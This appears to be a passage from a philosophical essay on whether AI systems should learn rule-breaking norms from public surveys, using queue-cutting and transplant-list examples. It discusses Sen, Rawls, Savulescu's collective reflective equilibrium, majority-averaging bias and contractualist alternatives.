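Savulescu and colleagues also defend a limited use of such data. Moral theories contradict each other, so a designer can't simply program the correct one. The theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose backgrounds may be unusual and whose answers also shift with the wording of a question. And in a democracy, public support counts somewhat in a policy's favour. These are good reasons to consider public opinion, but they don't show that a machine should follow it, as premise 1 requires.

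### Where agreement helps to make a rule right

A machine may have reason to follow what respondents accept about queues, because queue rules are partly conventions. A deli can hand out numbered tickets or expect newcomers to ask who is last, and either system is fair if everyone there follows it. Levine and colleagues observe that people treat rules as arrangements they can change by common agreement.

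In their work on AI, Levine and colleagues give an example of how agreement can change what is right. A town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and consented to it. The researchers think this justifies an exception. The ban protects the neighbours, who have waived that protection, so nobody has a complaint.

However, the consent has to come from the people who would hear the noise. The 301 online workers in the queue survey can't give away the place of a customer in a Chicago deli. Their answers are at most evidence of what that customer would say. Convention also settles only what could fairly go either way. It's fine for a deli's regulars either to let people refill their water without queuing or to make them wait, but they can't make it fine to leave a diabetic customer without sugar or to serve Roma customers last.

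The reply is even weaker for a treatment list. Savulescu (2025) writes in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that first come, first served is the standard medical approach to life-sustaining treatment. Doctors find it more comfortable because nobody appears to have made a decision. But a ventilator may then go to someone with little chance of surviving, while a later arrival who would have recovered dies. The later arrival has a serious complaint even if every doctor in the hospital agreed to the rule.

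Losses on a treatment list can also fall on the same people every time. Someone who gives way in the deli today may be the one asking next week, but a child with Down syndrome who gets low priority for a heart can't expect to gain from that practice later. Savulescu cites a study of major US children's transplant centres that found only 26 patients with Down syndrome listed for a heart between 1992 and 2020, although about one in 775 US babies has the condition. Those patients did about as well as other children. The children would have the same complaint even if a survey found that most people were content with this.

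Agreement among respondents mostly settles who may cut the line to get a spoon or join a friend, but it settles much less when the stakes are high or the same people always lose.

### Preferences and considered judgements

Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "acceptable" could mean what a person wants, what they judge right, or what they would judge right after careful thought. Awad and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) for the view that moral judgements are a form of preference. On that view, a preference graph is a natural way to store them.

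A single preference graph cannot fully represent Sen's view. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his essay "Rational Fools": "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments". Someone who prefers lamb to a vegetarian dish may wish they preferred the vegetarian dish. They have one ranking of dinners and another of the tastes they could have.

John, the man asked to give up his place in line, has a four-row table of preferences about letting people cut. Each row could go either way, so there are 16 possible tables, including his own. A moral judgement in Sen's sense ranks these tables, and John might rank his own below one that lets people in even when he is late. A SEP-net stores only one table, so it cannot represent that opinion.

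Sen also separates sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick, you have sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it's wrong and are ready to act against it, you have a commitment. Choices alone can't show which one someone has, so Sen thinks researchers must also use introspection and discussion. This favours surveys over watching queues. Survey respondents also answer a question about what is OK, which is closer to a moral judgement than to a wish.

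What respondents accept may still not be a considered judgement. John Rawls set out seven requirements for considered judgements in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The queue survey clearly meets two of them.

| What Rawls required | The queue survey |
|---|---|
| The verdict has no consequences for the judge | Yes |
| The judge has nothing to gain from it | Yes |
| The case is real, and preferably ordinary | Ordinary but invented |
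| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a say | No |
| The judge feels certain | Unknown |
| Competent judges agree, on different occasions | Agreement varies by vignette; nobody repeated the survey |
| The judge didn't consciously apply a moral principle | Unknown |

Excluding invented cases seems too strict, since it would rule out nearly every experiment on moral judgement. Rawls's later account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, requires only the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly, and an attentive respondent may have all three. It matters more that respondents don't hear from the people involved. In a real deli, the cashier might mention that the clean spoons are across the room, or someone in line might say that they feel faint too.

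In 1951 Rawls looked for principles that would reproduce competent people's verdicts case by case, which is close to what Awad and colleagues do with a graph. In reflective equilibrium, the method he developed later, a person adjusts principles to fit judgements but also revises judgements that conflict with convincing principles. In the survey, most people would let a customer join a husband or wife who was ordering, but most wouldn't let someone join a friend at the front of the bathroom line. A respondent who saw the two cases together might decide that marriage shouldn't matter and change one answer. A program that fits a model to the answers can only try to reproduce the conflict.

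### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even if all the answers were considered judgements, premise 3 could fail, because different rules can match the same verdicts. "Serve people out of turn if their request is free" allows the spoon and refuses the soda. So does "serve people out of turn if they need something to finish a meal they queued for". But the first rule would let a customer skip the queue for a free sample of every cheese, and the second would not. If no vignette covers such a case, the survey gives a program no basis for choosing the better rule.

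Levine and colleagues describe a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". A doctor driving an ordinary car to a patient might be right to pass it, but an ambulance driver on a social visit shouldn't. A model that had learned to recognise ambulances would usually be right but would get both of these cases wrong, because the sign exists to get help to people, and a vehicle's shape is only a clue to whether it is being used for that.

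Awad and colleagues plan to move from classifying acts to generating ways of breaking a rule that best fit people's moral preferences. This would make such mistakes more serious, because a classifier only rates the cases it is given, while a planner searches for acts that the model rates highly, and some of those will be rated too highly.

### A minority's share of the decisions

Fitting one model to many people also means combining judgements that conflict. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature of a crash, then averaged the weights.

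Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. Think of each group's weights as an arrow. Let α be the minority's share of the population and φ the angle between the arrows. The average then points at an angle γ from the majority's arrow, where

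tan γ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

If cases vary evenly in every direction, the minority wins a fraction γ/φ of the disputes. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when the arrows are at right angles and about 13% when they are 150° apart. The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the angle between the arrows widens.

Dishonest answers make this worse. Suppose 70 people care only about how much a customer needs to go first, and 30 care only about how quickly the cashier can serve them. An honest average gives speed some weight. But if the 70 pretend to dislike quick requests, reporting 0.90 for need and −0.43 for speed, the weight on speed becomes

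0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0

and the machine ignores the minority. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this. Whenever the two groups reach a stable point, where neither could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. There is no stable point if the groups are almost opposed and similar in size.

People paid to answer questions about spoons have little reason to lie, so dishonest answers are a greater threat to treatment lists than to deli lines. But a table of majority answers fails the minority even when everyone is honest. In the bathroom line, for example, the machine always refused, although 45 of 100 respondents had said yes.

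Choosing one respondent at random for each decision and following that person's view would give the minority influence in proportion to its size, and nobody would gain by lying. The person with the bowel disease would get in 45% of the time. But two customers with the same need could get different answers, and economists have long thought that this leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting rule can reconcile conflicting values, and recommend that people also discuss them.

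### Surveys as one input to deliberation

Savulescu and colleagues have a procedure for this, called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* summarises it in three steps. Researchers collect the views of the public and of experts, screen them for prejudice and bias, and look for policies that fit both the remaining views and the main ethical theories.

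Savulescu applies it to a choice between rescuing one sailor and rescuing five. In a survey of 109 people, only two wanted to toss a coin, which would give all six sailors an equal chance. Utilitarianism favours rescuing the five. People who had to agree on a rule before learning which sailor they were would also favour this, because it gives each of them a five in six chance of rescue, compared with one in two from a coin toss. The policy is hard to reject because public opinion and two major theories support it.

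Savulescu and colleagues give public attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree and less where there is an ethical consensus, which is much better than following every majority. A survey could then largely settle whether someone who only wants tap water may skip the queue, but it couldn't justify discrimination.

But somebody has to do the screening, and Savulescu admits that it isn't clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way. In another survey, people wanted to save a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old even if each would live 20 more years. Utilitarianism gives no reason to choose the younger person, but Savulescu suggests that this person has had less of a good life and deserves more. Someone with enough theories to choose from could probably defend most popular preferences this way. The philosopher Peter Singer has called reflective equilibrium in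 general "close to vacuous", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its defenders reply that it does rule out treating any class of judgements as settled in advance.

In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the procedure with referendums, which they say often miss the reasoning behind people's votes. A survey that collects only "yes" or "no" has the same weakness.

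### Rights that no majority can override

A designer could instead set some protections that survey results cannot change. For example, the machine could be required never to count race or disability against a customer, and always to serve a medical emergency first. Survey answers would then decide only what these rules left open. Savulescu quotes the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights, and thinks that in many countries it is probably unlawful to deny children with Down syndrome an equal chance of a heart transplant because of their quality of life. If the rules included a right of access for disabled people, the 55 refusals in the bathroom example would have no effect.

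But a right is also a written rule, so people can follow its wording and defeat its purpose. During the pandemic, many people in Britain believed that age limits for ventilators would break discrimination law, though others disputed this. According to Savulescu, doctors instead used "frailty", which the law didn't list as a protected category, as a proxy for a patient's chance of survival, length of survival and quality of life.

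A fitted model could do the same without anyone intending it. If it favours customers whom the cashier can serve quickly, it will tend to put many older and disabled people last, even though it has no variable for age or disability. Rights also don't determine which of two emergencies should come first, or whether to grant most requests for a spoon.

### What the people affected could agree to

Resource-rational contractualism, which Levine and colleagues proposed for AI in 2025, relies on agreement instead of majority opinion. Under this proposal, a machine should aim for the deal that the people affected would reach under ideal conditions, and use less demanding methods when working out that deal would take too many resources. A deal counts only if each person expects to do better than with their best alternative, and nobody has deceived, manipulated or coerced them. This protects minorities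 in a way that voting doesn't, because a majority that wanted to serve Roma customers last would need those customers to agree.

A machine can save effort by replacing a real discussion with a simulated one, or with the stored result of an earlier one. It can also settle a whole class of cases at once. A citizens' assembly is a real discussion, universalization is a simplified simulation, and "back of the line" is a stored rule. If the machine records the agreement behind a rule, it can return to that agreement when circumstances change. That would help with the free cheese and the ambulance, where matching past verdicts isn't enough. Survey answers would still be useful as evidence of what people want.

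In a single case, someone in the line usually loses. Suppose that when a diabetic customer is let in, the one person waiting loses 1 unit and the customer gains 10. Without payment, the person waiting has no selfish reason to agree. Levine and colleagues use a formula that multiplies the gains, which gives −1 × 10 = −10. With two people waiting, it gives −1 × −1 × 10 = 10, which looks like a success although two of the three are worse off. The formula therefore needs a condition that nobody loses, which their definition of a deal includes.

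A general policy can pass that test. If the two customers are equally likely to be the one in need, each expects to gain (10 − 1)/2, or 4.5, and both should agree. But their agreement depends on how the designer describes the policy. People who know they don't have diabetes gain nothing from "diabetic customers first", while almost everyone could gain from "medical emergencies first". Agreement also depends on what people would have without a deal. Giving way is a loss compared with an orderly line, but a line with exceptions may be better for everybody than a scramble for the counter.

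Someone who can never expect to benefit from an agreement is harder to include in it. Rawls's solution was to imagine people agreeing on rules without knowing who they will be, so that anyone might turn out to be a child with Down syndrome. Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would still hold under a different version of contractualism, but different versions can lead to different decisions, so the designer has to choose between them.

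No one in a simulated negotiation has actually agreed to anything. Levine and colleagues suggest having AI systems argue on behalf of different groups and letting a human committee accept or reject the result.

Real bargaining is also on their list of methods, and it gives a machine at a deli till a simpler option. The machine can ask the five people in line whether anyone minds, which takes a few seconds and gets consent from the people entitled to give it. It would still have to interpret silence, since people who mind may say nothing, as in Milgram's lines.
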